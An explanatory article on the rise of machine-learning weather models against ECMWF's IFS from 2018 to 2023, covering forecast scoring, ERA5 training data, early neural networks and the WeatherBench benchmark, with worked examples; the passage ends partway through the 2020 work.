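# How machine-learning weather models overtook ECMWF's forecast system, 2018 to 2023

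## How global weather forecasts are made and scored

A machine-learning weather model is a neural network trained on past weather to compute the future state of the atmosphere from its present state. In 2018 such networks were less accurate than coarse physical models. By 2023 several of them matched or beat, on standard scores, the main single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre based in Reading, England. Most of the gain came in little more than a year. *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* (Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, 2023), written by ECMWF staff, dates the rapid change to between February 2022 and April 2023.

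### From observations to a forecast

The established method is numerical weather prediction (NWP), which forecasts the weather by solving the physical equations of the atmosphere on a grid. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) traces the idea to Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes, who proposed at the turn of the twentieth century that anyone who knew the present state of the air well enough could calculate its future from the laws of physics. A group in Princeton ran the first computer forecasts in 1950, for weather that had already happened, and a group in Stockholm made the first real-time ones in 1954. Forecasts using the full set of equations became possible only with the supercomputers of the 1970s.

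A modern forecast starts with observations from satellites, weather balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. These leave large gaps, and many satellite instruments measure radiation, from which temperature or humidity must be inferred. Forecasters therefore combine the observations with a short forecast started a few hours earlier, which gives a complete and fairly accurate picture of the current atmosphere. This step is called data assimilation.

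ECMWF has used a method called 4D-Var (four-dimensional variational assimilation) since 1997. It takes the short forecast as a first guess and works out what each instrument would have measured if the guess were right. Leaving aside a correction for biased instruments, the misfit is

$$d = y_o - H(x)$$

where $y_o$ is the set of observations, $x$ is the state of the atmosphere at the start of a time window some hours long, and $H$ stands for two operations: running the model forward to the time of each observation, and converting the result into the quantity that the instrument measures. The system then adjusts $x$ to reduce the misfit, but only as far as the uncertainties of the first guess and of the observations justify.

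Suppose the first guess for the height of a pressure surface is 5,500 m, with a typical error of 10 m, and a balloon measures it at 5,520 m, with a typical error of 20 m. The best estimate weights each value by one over its squared error, so the guess counts four times as much as the balloon measurement, which gives 5,504 m. The real calculation does this for all variables over the whole globe at once, and a measurement in one place also shifts the estimate in the places around it.

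Data assimilation produces a complete estimate of the atmosphere's state, called the analysis. Forecasters start the next forecast from it and also use it to check the forecasts they made days earlier for the same moment.

The model starts from the analysis and steps forward in time. It uses equations for the motion of air on a rotating planet, the conservation of mass and energy, and the relation between pressure, density and temperature in a gas. Nobody can solve these equations exactly, so the model divides the atmosphere into cells and time into short steps, and at each step it computes how the wind, pressure and temperature in every cell change. In 2015, Bauer and colleagues put the number of points at about half a billion per step. Many important processes, such as thunderstorms, turbulence near the ground and the formation of cloud droplets, are smaller than a cell. The model represents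 them with parameterizations, which are simplified formulas for their average effect on the whole cell. It produces global fields of wind, temperature, humidity and other variables at many heights, at intervals of a few hours, out to ten or fifteen days.

### The IFS, HRES and the ensemble

ECMWF's physical forecast system, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), includes both the model and the data assimilation. ECMWF upgrades it about once or twice a year. In the years up to 2023, the IFS produced two main forecasts for the coming days.

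HRES, the high-resolution forecast, was a single run from the best available analysis, on a grid of about 9 km with 137 vertical levels. Runs starting at midnight and noon UTC forecast ten days ahead, and the two runs in between forecast slightly less than four. According to *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark that Google researchers built with ECMWF staff, a fifteen-day run of the IFS on a 9 km grid takes about 52 minutes on 64 computing nodes with 128 processor cores each. Because data assimilation also took time, an HRES forecast reached its users roughly six to seven hours after its nominal start.

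ECMWF also ran an ensemble (ENS) to estimate the uncertainty in its forecasts. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is no longer useful, and a single run doesn't show how soon that will happen. The ensemble consisted of one unperturbed control run and 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states and small random changes to the parameterized physics. Until the 2023 upgrade, it used a coarser grid of about 18 km. Forecasters can place more trust in the forecast when the 50 members stay close together, and they can use the spread among members to estimate the probabilities of different outcomes.

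The ensemble mean is the average of the members. It does not look like any real atmosphere, because a storm that the members place in 50 slightly different positions is smoothed into a broad, weak feature. It still scores very well on average error, since averaging removes the details on which the members disagree. Any claim that a model "beats ECMWF" therefore depends on whether the model is compared with HRES or with the ensemble mean, which is much harder to beat at long range.

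ECMWF replaced the name HRES with "Ensemble Control Forecast" in May 2026, after the two forecasts had become identical, according to its *Forecaster User Guide*. The 2022 and 2023 papers on machine-learning models all use the old name.

### What Z500 shows

A global forecast contains hundreds of fields, and the one meteorologists have long scored first is Z500, the geopotential at the 500 hPa pressure level. Geopotential is the energy needed to lift one kilogram from sea level to a given point, and dividing it by the acceleration of gravity gives a height in metres. The 500 hPa level is about 5.5 km up, and because surface pressure is around 1,000 hPa, about half of the atmosphere's mass lies below that level.

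On a map of this height, the low areas, called troughs, hold cold air and tend to go with unsettled weather, while the high areas, called ridges, hold warm air and tend to go with settled weather. Outside the tropics, the wind at this level blows roughly along the contours, so the map also shows where the flow will carry weather systems. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the Google DeepMind model of that name, uses Z500 as its headline field because it captures the pressure pattern at the synoptic scale (the scale of whole highs and lows).

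Z500 is also a smooth field, which makes it easier to forecast than rain or gusts, so a model can score well on it and still do poorly on weather at the ground. Some papers give Z500 errors in metres and others in the units of geopotential, m²/s². An error of 10 m is equivalent to about 98 m²/s².

### RMSE

The root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical size of a forecast's error, and lower is better. For one variable at one lead time, the lead time being the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it is for, Rasp and colleagues define it as

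$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{TIJ}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_i\,\bigl(f_{t,i,j}-o_{t,i,j}\bigr)^2}$$

Here $f$ is the forecast value and $o$ the value in the analysis that serves as the truth. The sums run over $T$ forecasts, $I$ latitudes and $J$ longitudes. The weight $w_i$ corrects for the shape of the grid. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a grid cell at 60 degrees north covers only half the area of one on the equator, and without a correction the polar regions would count for far too much. The weight is the cell's share of the Earth's surface compared with the average cell:

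$$w_i = \frac{\sin\theta_i^{\text{upper}}-\sin\theta_i^{\text{lower}}}{\frac{1}{I}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\bigl(\sin\theta_k^{\text{upper}}-\sin\theta_k^{\text{lower}}\bigr)}$$

where the two angles are the latitudes of the cell's upper and lower edges.

This example uses invented numbers for a single forecast of the height of the 500 hPa level on a planet with only three cells, one for each band of latitude. "Normal" means the long-term average for that place and time of year.

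| Band | Weight | Normal (m) | Forecast (m) | Analysis (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90°S to 30°S | 0.75 | 5,300 | 5,260 | 5,220 | +40 |
| 30°S to 30°N | 1.50 | 5,850 | 5,870 | 5,860 | +10 |
| 30°N to 90°N | 0.75 | 5,500 | 5,540 | 5,560 | −20 |

The squared errors are 1,600, 100 and 400. Multiplied by the weights, they become 1,200, 150 and 300, which add up to 1,650. A third of that is 550, and its square root is 23.5 m. The weighted average of the plain errors, ignoring their signs, would be 20 m. RMSE is higher because squaring makes the one large error count disproportionately, which greatly affects any model trained to minimize squared error.

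In practice, evaluators first average all forecasts onto a common 1.5-degree grid, the World Meteorological Organization's standard. The scoring therefore doesn't penalize coarse models for lacking fine detail or reward finer models for predicting it correctly.

### ACC

Whether an RMSE of 23.5 m is good depends on the season and the place. The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) is easier to interpret. It measures how well the pattern of forecast departures from normal matches the pattern of actual departures. If raw heights were compared instead, even a worthless forecast would correlate well, because the 500 hPa level is always higher over the tropics than over the poles.

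Write $f'$ for the forecast minus the normal value and $o'$ for the analysis minus the normal value. For a single forecast,

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_i\, f'_{i,j}\, o'_{i,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} w_i\, f'^{\,2}_{i,j}\;\sum_{i,j} w_i\, o'^{\,2}_{i,j}}}$$

and the published score is the average over many forecasts. A value of 1 means a perfect match of pattern, 0 means no relation, and −1 means a forecast with every departure the wrong way round.

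On the toy planet, the forecast departures are −40, +20 and +40 m, and the actual departures are −80, +10 and +60 m. The weighted products add up to 4,500. The weighted squares add up to 3,000 for the forecast departures and 7,650 for the actual ones, and the square root of 3,000 × 7,650 is about 4,791. The ACC is 4,500 divided by 4,791, or 0.94.

This forecast had the pattern right but made the departures in the far south and far north too weak, and the ACC hardly reflects that. Halving every forecast departure, to −20, +10 and +20 m, would leave the ACC unchanged at 0.94 but raise the RMSE from 23.5 to 36 m. The two scores measure different errors, which is one reason papers usually report both.

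Two thresholds recur in the literature. Below 0.6, according to ECMWF, a forecast's placing of highs and lows no longer has practical value. A single IFS forecast typically falls to that level at around day 8 or 9, and the ensemble mean at around day 10. Bauer and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as a high degree of accuracy. The 0.6 limit is a rule of thumb from experience, but some algebra shows roughly what it means. If the forecast departures are on average as large as the real ones, with typical size $\sigma$, then

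$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,(1-\mathrm{ACC})}$$

A forecast that gives the normal value everywhere has an RMSE of $\sigma$. At an ACC of 0.5, the real forecast is no better than that, which agrees with the interpretation in an earlier edition of the guide (ECMWF, 2015). Its error is still 89% of $\sigma$ at an ACC of 0.6, and 63% at 0.8.

### The yardstick and its slow rise

HRES became the forecast that machine-learning models had to beat. Rasp and colleagues chose it as their main baseline because meteorologists generally regard the IFS as the best global system on standard measures for the medium range, up to about two weeks ahead. Lam and colleagues likewise call HRES the top deterministic system in operation, where "deterministic" means giving one answer without probabilities. Nearly all the machine-learning models of 2022 and 2023 also produced one answer per start time, which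 made HRES the natural comparison. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) still found ECMWF ahead of other centres overall for conditions above the surface, though some had overtaken it for surface weather at short range.

Forecasts had improved slowly. Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of useful range per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. The gain came gradually from better observations, better use of satellite data, finer grids, improved parameterizations and faster computers.

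One of ECMWF's two primary measures of its own progress is the lead time at which the ACC of the HRES forecast of Z500 drops to 0.8 in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. This measure is noisy because some years have more predictable weather than others. To separate real improvement from the effect of easier years, ECMWF compares its current forecasts with a second set made with an unchanging 2016 version of the IFS. Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) use this fixed reference in *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* to plot the improvement of the IFS over two decades.

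How much forecasts could still improve on HRES is less certain. Rasp and colleagues cite studies that put the practical limit of forecasting in the middle latitudes at about 10 days and the limit set by chaos at about 15. By those estimates, better models could close roughly half of the five-day gap and better starting states the other half. A machine-learning model that starts from ECMWF's own analysis can gain only the half that comes from better modelling.

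### ERA5, the training data

A network that learns from past weather needs a long, uniform record of it. The archive of old analyses is not uniform, because ECMWF has changed its forecast system many times and the errors in the analyses changed with it. To produce a uniform record, called a reanalysis, ECMWF runs data assimilation again over all the historical observations with one fixed version of the system.

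ERA5 is ECMWF's fifth such reanalysis, and all the main models of 2022 and 2023 were trained on it. It gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour from 1940 to the present. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes how ECMWF produced it with the version of the IFS in operation between March and November 2016, on a 31 km grid with 137 levels. Users can download it on a regular 0.25-degree grid, about 28 km at the equator, and on 37 pressure levels from 1,000 hPa near the ground to 1 hPa high in the stratosphere.

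A 0.25-degree grid has 721 × 1,440 points, a little over a million. GraphCast uses 5 surface variables and 6 more on each of the 37 levels, which makes 227 numbers per point and about 236 million for one moment. Models are commonly trained on the 39 years from 1979 to 2017, which contain about 342,000 hourly moments. ERA5 goes back further, but developers start in 1979 because the earlier decades have very little satellite data and are less accurate, as Ben Bouallègue and colleagues explain.

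ERA5 also shows how much the IFS improved in a decade. Its predecessor, ERA-Interim, used a 2006 version of the system. Hersbach and colleagues compared forecasts of the same past weather from both versions and found that those from the newer one stayed skilful for up to one day longer, which fits the rate of improvement that Bauer and colleagues had given.

ERA5 is an estimate made by combining observations with a physical model, though people often call it "observed weather". Observations keep it accurate where instruments are dense, but where they are sparse, or where nothing measures a variable directly, it relies more on the 2016 IFS, including that model's parameterizations and their faults. Rainfall is the clearest case. Rasp and colleagues warn that ERA5 sometimes differs greatly from rain gauges, and Lam and colleagues left precipitation out of their comparison with HRES for a similar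 reason. The problem is much smaller for Z500.

So a network that reproduces ERA5 perfectly would also reproduce these faults, and a test against ERA5 would not reveal them. A trained network also still depends on the IFS. Chantry and colleagues point out that it needs an analysis to start from, which comes from ECMWF's data assimilation. In most published tests, the developers started their models from ERA5, which for some start times uses later observations than HRES had.

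### How a network learns to forecast

The physical model and the network both turn one state of the atmosphere into a later one. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues call the first deductive, because it derives the forecast from physical laws, and the second inductive, because it generalizes from examples. More computing power improves a physical model, but Lam and colleagues note that a larger archive of past weather does not improve it directly. Experts have to study the errors and write better formulas, whereas a network learns from the archive itself.

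A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GraphCast has 36.7 million of them. The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are meaningless. Training then repeats one cycle many times. The computer feeds the network an ERA5 state, say for noon on some day in 1994, and the network predicts the state six hours later. The computer compares this prediction with the ERA5 state for 18:00 and combines the differences into one number, the loss, which for most of these models is a form of mean squared error. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

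A model with a single parameter, $a$, shows how the computer finds that direction. The model predicts tomorrow's departure from normal as $a$ times today's. Today's departure is 100 m, tomorrow's turns out to be 80 m, and $a$ starts at 0.5. The prediction is 50 m, the error 30 m and the squared error 900. With $a$ at 0.51, the prediction would be 51 m and the squared error 841. Raising $a$ lowers the loss, so the computer raises it a little and moves on to the next example. This procedure is called gradient descent. For a network with millions of parameters, backpropagation computes all the directions in one pass, without testing each parameter separately.

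A network with enough parameters can partly memorize its training examples, so it does well on them and badly on anything new. Developers guard against this by holding back whole years of data. They fit the parameters on the training years, use one or more validation years to choose between versions of the model, and report scores only for test years used for neither. While developing GraphCast, Lam and colleagues trained it on data from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on data from 2018 onward. WeatherBench 2 scores all models on 2020. Holding back whole years is safer than holding back randomly chosen hours, because the weather at 13:00 is nearly the same as at 12:00, and a network trained on one would score misleadingly well on the other.

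### Rollout and direct prediction

A network trained to predict the weather six hours ahead can produce a ten-day forecast if each prediction is fed back in as the next input, for forty steps in all. This process is called a rollout. Physical models also advance step by step, but their steps are much shorter. A rollout lets one network serve all lead times and yields a continuous sequence in which a storm can form, move and decay. The drawback is that errors build up. From the second step on, the input is the network's own slightly wrong output, which may differ from anything in ERA5, and a small error that recurs at every step can ruin a forecast by day 5 even if it is too small to notice at hour 6.

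In direct prediction, the developer trains a network to go straight from today's state to a later one, such as the state five days from now, so errors can't build up over repeated steps. But each lead time needs its own network, or at least its own setting, and nothing ensures that the map for day 4 leads plausibly to the map for day 5. The task is also harder than predicting six hours ahead, when the weather at a point depends mostly on its surroundings. In five days, weather systems can travel thousands of kilometres and change completely.

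## The first neural network forecasts and the WeatherBench benchmark, 2018 to 2021

Neural network forecasts of the whole globe began in 2018 with small networks on very coarse grids. Most predicted only one or two fields. Over the next three years, researchers learned how to adapt networks to the Earth's spherical shape and how to keep forecasts from deteriorating as a network ran repeatedly on its own output. By 2021 the best network was about as accurate as a version of ECMWF's IFS model with a grid of roughly 200 km, but still much less accurate than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast.

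### A convolutional layer on a weather map

Most of these networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a design from image recognition. A gridded weather map is structured like a digital photograph, with each grid point as a pixel and each variable at each level as a channel, comparable to red, green or blue in a colour image.

A convolutional layer contains a number of filters, which are small squares of weights, often three by three. The computer lays a filter over one patch of the map, multiplies the nine values there by the nine weights, adds up the products and a constant, and writes the result at the centre of the patch on a new map. It then moves the filter along by one point and repeats the sum until it has covered the map. With several input channels, the filter has nine weights for each of them:

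$$y_{i,j} = R\Bigl(b + \sum_{c}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1} w_{c,m,n}\,x_{c,\,i+m,\,j+n}\Bigr)$$

Here $x_c$ is an input channel, $w$ the weights and $b$ the constant. $R$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

If the middle row of a filter is −½, 0, ½ and its other weights are zero, it gives 30 for three neighbouring heights of 5,520, 5,540 and 5,580 m, from west to east. This is the average rise in metres per grid cell. Outside the tropics, this slope indicates how strongly the air flows north or south, because the wind roughly follows the contours. Gradient descent finds such weights during training. A layer typically has between 32 and 128 filters. Each produces its own map, and the next layer applies its filters to all of those maps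 together.

This design needs few parameters. A grid of 32 by 64 has 2,048 points, so a layer that connected every point to every other would need about 4.2 million weights for a single field, whereas a three-by-three filter needs nine. The same filter is applied everywhere, so lows over the Pacific and the Atlantic both help to train it. However, a layer of three-by-three filters carries information only one cell in each direction, so many of the early networks used an encoder–decoder design. They merged blocks of four points into one, applied filters to the coarser map, where three cells span a larger area, and then expanded the result to the original grid.

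### The trouble with a round planet

The atmosphere, unlike a photograph, has no edges, but a latitude-longitude grid does. The left and right edges of the grid are neighbours on the ground, so a filter at one edge needs values from the other. Programmers can supply these easily, though some of the first networks did without them. The top and bottom edges are harder because the next point beyond the north pole lies on the other side of the globe, half the map's width away. Several early networks filled in zeros instead.

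The grid also distorts distances. With cells of 5.625 degrees, three adjacent cells span about 1,900 km at the equator, 940 km at 60 degrees north and 90 km in the row nearest the pole. The same filter therefore covers a whole weather system in one place and a small piece of one in another. Because of the Earth's rotation, air circles a low anticlockwise in the northern hemisphere and clockwise in the southern. A filter that suits one hemisphere is wrong for the other unless the network can tell them apart, for example through an extra input channel containing the latitude of each point.

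### One-hour steps on a 6-degree grid

Dueben and Bauer (2018), in *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models*, trained their networks at ECMWF on 67,200 hourly ERA5 maps of Z500 from 2010 to 2017, reduced to a 6-degree grid of 60 by 31 points. Their global network took in every grid point at once and predicted the change at each over the next hour. Their local network predicted the change at a single point from a square of up to nine by nine points centred on it, along with the latitude, the longitude and the time of day and year. They applied the local network to each point in turn, much as a convolutional layer applies a filter.

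The global network did little better than persistence, a forecast that nothing will change. The local network did much better, perhaps because it had far fewer parameters and far more training examples. Based on the published dimensions, the global network had about 17 million parameters and only 67,200 maps to train on, most of them nearly the same as the map an hour before. The largest local network had about 29,000 parameters and tens of millions of examples, because each point on each map was a separate example.

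For forecasts beyond one hour, Dueben and Bauer borrowed a method from physical models, which combines the last three predicted changes to make each step more accurate:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \tfrac{1}{12}\,\bigl(23f_n - 16f_{n-1} + 5f_{n-2}\bigr)$$

where $x_n$ is the map at hour $n$ and $f_n$ is the network's prediction of the change over the following hour. They had first tried steps of six hours and of a day, with very limited success. In a physical model of this type, a step must be short enough that nothing travels much more than a cell, and the same reasoning led them to hourly data.

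The local network beat persistence for the full five days, but it beat a run of the IFS on an even coarser grid only at the beginning of the forecast. Part of that early lead came from converting the coarse run to the 6-degree grid, which gave it an error before the forecast started. The scores also come from only ten forecasts. Dueben and Bauer needed special networks at the poles, where all 60 points of a row are the same place. With the larger squares, a chequerboard pattern grew there and ruined the forecast. Holding the polar rows fixed at their starting values kept the forecasts stable for up to about two weeks, and no version stayed stable for longer.

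### Practice on simplified climates

The satellite record covers only 40 years, but a climate model can simulate centuries of weather. In 2018 Sebastian Scher of Stockholm University therefore trained a CNN on the output of PUMA, a very simple climate model with no mountains, oceans or moisture, which he set to permanent northern winter. The network forecast the simulated weather skilfully, and long rollouts produced a stable and reasonable climate.

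Scher and Messori (2019), in *Weather and climate forecasting with neural networks*, then applied the same network to more complex simulations. They ran PUMA with seasons and PLASIM, which adds mountains and a water cycle, and kept 800 years of daily output from each. The network received two wind components, temperature and geopotential at ten levels and predicted the same 40 maps one day later. For longer forecasts, they repeatedly fed its predictions back in as input. Accuracy fell as the simulated weather became more complex, but the forecasts still beat persistence, which assumes the weather stays the same, at nearly all lead times. For PLASIM, they did so until around day 9.

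Scher and Messori also varied the training data from 1 year to 800. One-day forecasts improved steeply up to about 100 years and only slightly after that. For one version of PLASIM, doubling the data from 100 to 200 years improved the one-day forecasts but worsened the six-day ones. Scher and Messori suggest that the network trained on 200 years made smaller errors at first, but that those errors grew faster. A low error after one step therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast after many steps, a problem that returned in nearly every later model.

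Rollouts over several decades stayed stable, but their climate was unrealistic. In some years whole seasons were missing.

Scher and Messori ran a short test on real weather, using the same ERA5 maps as Dueben and Bauer, and reached the opposite conclusion about time steps. Their one-hour network was unstable, while their 24-hour network did about as well as Dueben and Bauer's hourly one. They think network design may explain the difference, because a stack of convolutional layers could carry out several short steps within one long one. Networks trained directly for a given lead time generally gave the best results at that lead time, which favours direct prediction over rollout.

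### Six-hour steps over the Northern Hemisphere

In *Can Machines Learn to Predict Weather?* (2019), Jonathan Weyn and Dale Durran of the University of Washington and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research trained an encoder–decoder CNN on much more real weather. They used 24 years of an American reanalysis, from 1979 to 2002, on a 2.5-degree grid of the Northern Hemisphere, and tested on 2007 to 2010. The network had six convolutional layers and at most about 200,000 parameters. It took two maps six hours apart and predicted the next two, which worked significantly better than predicting one map from one map. Unlike Scher's network, it joined the left and right edges of the map.

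The simplest version used only the height of the 500 hPa level. Another added the thickness of the layer between 700 and 300 hPa, which depends on the layer's temperature. Storms draw energy from temperature contrasts, so thickness helps show where they will grow. Adding it improved the forecasts modestly.

Weyn and colleagues compared the networks with the barotropic vorticity equation, the basis of the first computer forecasts in 1950:

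$$\frac{D}{Dt}\,(\zeta + 2\Omega\sin\phi) = 0$$

Here $\zeta$ is the spin of the air relative to the ground, $\Omega$ the Earth's rate of rotation and $\phi$ the latitude. In the equation, a parcel of air keeps its total spin as it moves, so forecasts made with it can move weather systems but can't strengthen or weaken them. The CNN that used only 500 hPa heights easily beat these forecasts at lead times up to three days. It could also forecast large changes in the strength of weather systems, so it had learned something about storm growth that the equation leaves out. The networks did not beat the operational American physical model, which had a finer grid and many more variables.

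Weyn and colleagues had also tried a network whose last layer connected every grid point to every other, and it scored slightly better than the purely convolutional one. They dropped it because halving the grid spacing would have multiplied the memory it needed by 16.

### WeatherBench

By the end of 2019 nobody could say which of these networks was best, because the studies had used different data, grids, test periods and scores. Scher's networks had also mostly forecast a simulated atmosphere rather than the real one. *WeatherBench* (Rasp and colleagues, 2020) set a common test. Dueben, Scher and Weyn all worked on it, so it drew on all three earlier lines of work.

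WeatherBench interpolated ERA5 data for 1979 to 2018 onto three coarser grids, with spacings of about 5.6, 2.8 and 1.4 degrees. The coarsest has 32 by 64 points, about 625 km apart at the equator. The coarser grids made the data manageable. In the original ERA5, a single variable on a single level takes almost 700 GB, while the WeatherBench data set on the coarsest grid, with eight variables on 13 levels and several surface fields, takes 191 GB.

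WeatherBench reserves 2017 and 2018 for testing. Every forecast has to predict Z500 and the temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, three and five days ahead. Temperature at 2 m and six-hour rainfall are secondary targets. Rasp and colleagues score everything on the coarsest grid, and found that finer grids changed their baseline scores by less than 1%. The main score is RMSE, calculated by taking the square root for each forecast and then averaging. This gives slightly lower numbers than the formula in WeatherBench 2, the later version of the benchmark, so scores from the two versions are not exactly comparable.

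The ACC values differ more because Rasp and colleagues measured departures from a single average over all seasons, not from the normal value for the time of year. Predicting that January is colder than July therefore raises a forecast's score. Even a forecast that always gives the average for the calendar week reaches an ACC of 0.65, so the usual 0.6 threshold has no meaning here.

The table below gives the Z500 errors of the benchmark's baseline forecasts, with the five-day error converted to metres in the last column.

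| Forecast | 3 days (m²/s²) | 5 days (m²/s²) | 5 days (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 936 | 1,033 | 105 |
| Weekly climatology | 816 | 816 | 83 |
| Linear regression, direct | 693 | 783 | 80 |
| CNN, direct | 626 | 757 | 77 |
| CNN, iterated | 1,114 | 1,559 | 159 |
| IFS on a 2.8-degree grid (T42) | 489 | 743 | 76 |
| IFS on a 1.9-degree grid (T63) | 268 | 463 | 47 |
| Operational IFS | 154 | 334 | 34 |

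### What the gaps mean

Weekly climatology is the average for each of the 52 calendar weeks. It uses no information about the current weather, so its error of 816 is the typical size of a departure from normal. Any forecast with a larger error is less accurate than the weekly average.

The direct CNN was a deliberately simple network with five layers and 313,858 parameters. Rasp and colleagues trained one version to forecast three days ahead and another to forecast five. Its error was 23% lower than that of weekly climatology at three days, but only 7% lower at five. Linear regression, which predicts each point as a weighted sum of all the points on today's map, was nearly as accurate at five days. The CNN's filters let it use less than a tenth as many parameters as the regression, but it captured little beyond linear relations.

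Some of this weakness came from the inputs, which were only Z500 and the 850 hPa temperature, with no wind or moisture. The network's five layers of five-by-five filters also reached just ten cells in each direction, or about 4,400 km at 45 degrees north, and atmospheric influences can travel farther than that in five days.

At five days the direct CNN nearly equalled the T42 run of the IFS, with an error of 757 against 743, but this reflects the weakness of the T42 run more than the skill of the network. Rasp and colleagues ran the IFS on coarse grids to provide physical baselines that needed a similar amount of computation, and a T42 forecast took only four and a half minutes on one 36-core machine. But ECMWF had tuned the parameterizations for a grid of about 10 km, and nobody retuned them for T42's 310 km grid. The T42 run also had fewer than half as many vertical levels as the T63 run.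 Going from T42 to T63 narrows the grid spacing by only a third, yet it cuts the five-day error from 743 to 463, so the coarse grid probably doesn't explain all of T42's error. The T63 run was a better test of the network, although it was untuned too.

The error fell again from T63 to the operational IFS, by 43% at three days and 28% at five. The operational IFS's five-day forecast had an error of 334, far below the 626 of the CNN's three-day forecast. The IFS led even though the scoring slightly favoured the networks. They started from ERA5, which also served as the truth, whereas the operational IFS started from its own analysis and so had a small error at hour zero.

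### Why the iterated CNN diverged

The iterated CNN had the same design as the direct one, but Rasp and colleagues trained it to predict six hours ahead. To forecast further, they repeatedly fed its predictions back in as input, using 12 steps to reach day 3 and 20 to reach day 5. It did well for about a day and a half, but by day 3 it was worse than persistence.

Its five-day RMSE of 1,559 is well above the roughly 1,150 expected from a forecast whose highs and lows are realistic but unrelated to the real ones. The lower figure is the typical departure from normal times the square root of two. An error this much larger means the maps no longer resembled weather.

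A simple model shows how this can happen. Let each step add a new error $\varepsilon$ and multiply the error already present by a factor $a$. After $n$ steps the total is

$$e_n = \varepsilon\,\frac{a^n - 1}{a - 1}$$

When $a$ is 1, the formula's limit is $n\varepsilon$, so the error after 20 steps is $20\varepsilon$, compared with $187\varepsilon$ when $a$ is 1.2. After one step, the error is $\varepsilon$ in both cases. Training on single six-hour steps therefore measures only $\varepsilon$ and does nothing to keep $a$ small, because the network doesn't receive its own flawed output until the rollout. The PLASIM network whose one-day forecasts improved while its six-day forecasts got worse is consistent with a smaller $\varepsilon$ and a larger $a$.

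The atmosphere and the IFS also amplify small errors, but physical equations keep the IFS's forecasts looking like weather, and a CNN has no such constraint. Iterated linear regression didn't diverge either, with an error of 810 at day 5, because a least-squares fit pulls uncertain predictions towards the average and repeating it mostly pulls them further that way.

Rasp and colleagues thought their simple network might have caused the instability, because Weyn and colleagues' 2019 model had stayed stable in two-week rollouts.

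### The cubed sphere and training over two steps

The Washington group's next model dealt with both the poles and the unstable rollouts. In *Improving data-driven global weather prediction using deep convolutional neural networks*, Weyn, Durran and Caruana (2020) projected the globe onto the six faces of a cube, four around the equator and one over each pole. Each face is a square of 48 by 48 cells, about 1.9 degrees wide at the centre of the equatorial faces. The cells vary much less in size than those of a latitude-longitude grid, and no row shrinks to a point. Where a filter overlaps the edge of a face, it takes the missing values from the neighbouring face. Some physical models, including the American one, use the same kind of grid.

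The four equatorial faces share one set of filters and the two polar faces share another. Weather systems rotate in opposite directions at the two poles, so the program flips the Arctic face before each convolution and flips it back afterwards.

The network was a U-Net, an encoder–decoder with shortcuts. It shrank each face from 48 cells across to 24 and then 12, where a three-by-three filter covers a large weather system, and then expanded it again. Shrinking loses detail, so the shortcuts copied the finer maps directly to the expanding half. The network had 672,080 parameters, whereas connecting all inputs to all outputs would have taken 18 billion. It predicted four fields: the heights of the 500 and 1,000 hPa levels, the thickness between 700 and 300 hPa, and the temperature at 2 m. It also received incoming sunlight, a map of land and sea, and the height of the ground.

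To stabilize the rollout, Weyn and colleagues changed the loss so that it covered several steps:

$$J_{\text{total}} = \sum_{n=1}^{T}\alpha_n\,J\bigl[x(t+n\Delta t),\;y(t+n\Delta t)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the true state, $y$ the network's prediction after $n$ passes, $J$ the mean squared error and $\alpha_n$ a weight, which they set to 1. They used two passes of 12 hours each. The second pass takes the network's own output as input, so a network that magnifies its own errors now gets a higher loss, and gradient descent moves the parameters away from that behaviour. In the simple model above, the loss now depends on $a$ as well as $\varepsilon$. Each extra pass slows training. There was also some sign that more passes made the forecasts too smooth, an early hint of the blurring in later models.

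All 210 of the new model's four-week test forecasts stayed stable. Its year-long forecasts were also stable and followed the seasons roughly correctly, though their weather varied too little from day to day. The 2019 model had beaten climatology up to about day 5, while the new model did so to just beyond day 7 and a physical forecast from ECMWF to just beyond day 9. The new model beat the T42 run at every lead time available for comparison but lost to the T63 run. On the WeatherBench measure, its errors were 373 at three days and 611 at five, compared with 1,114 and 1,559 for the iterated CNN.

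### A deeper network, pretrained on simulated climate

Rasp and Thuerey (2020), in *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations*, went back to direct prediction with a much larger network. They used a residual network, in which each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to its input:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + F_k(x_k)$$

If a block isn't needed, $F_k$ can stay close to zero and the input passes through nearly unchanged, which makes deep networks much easier to train. This network had 19 such blocks with two convolutional layers each, and about 6 million parameters, estimated from its dimensions. With so many layers, the input at any point on the 5.625-degree grid could affect the forecast at any other. The input had also grown from two maps to more than a hundred. It contained geopotential, temperature, two wind components and humidity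 at seven levels, along with surface fields, for the current time and six and twelve hours earlier.

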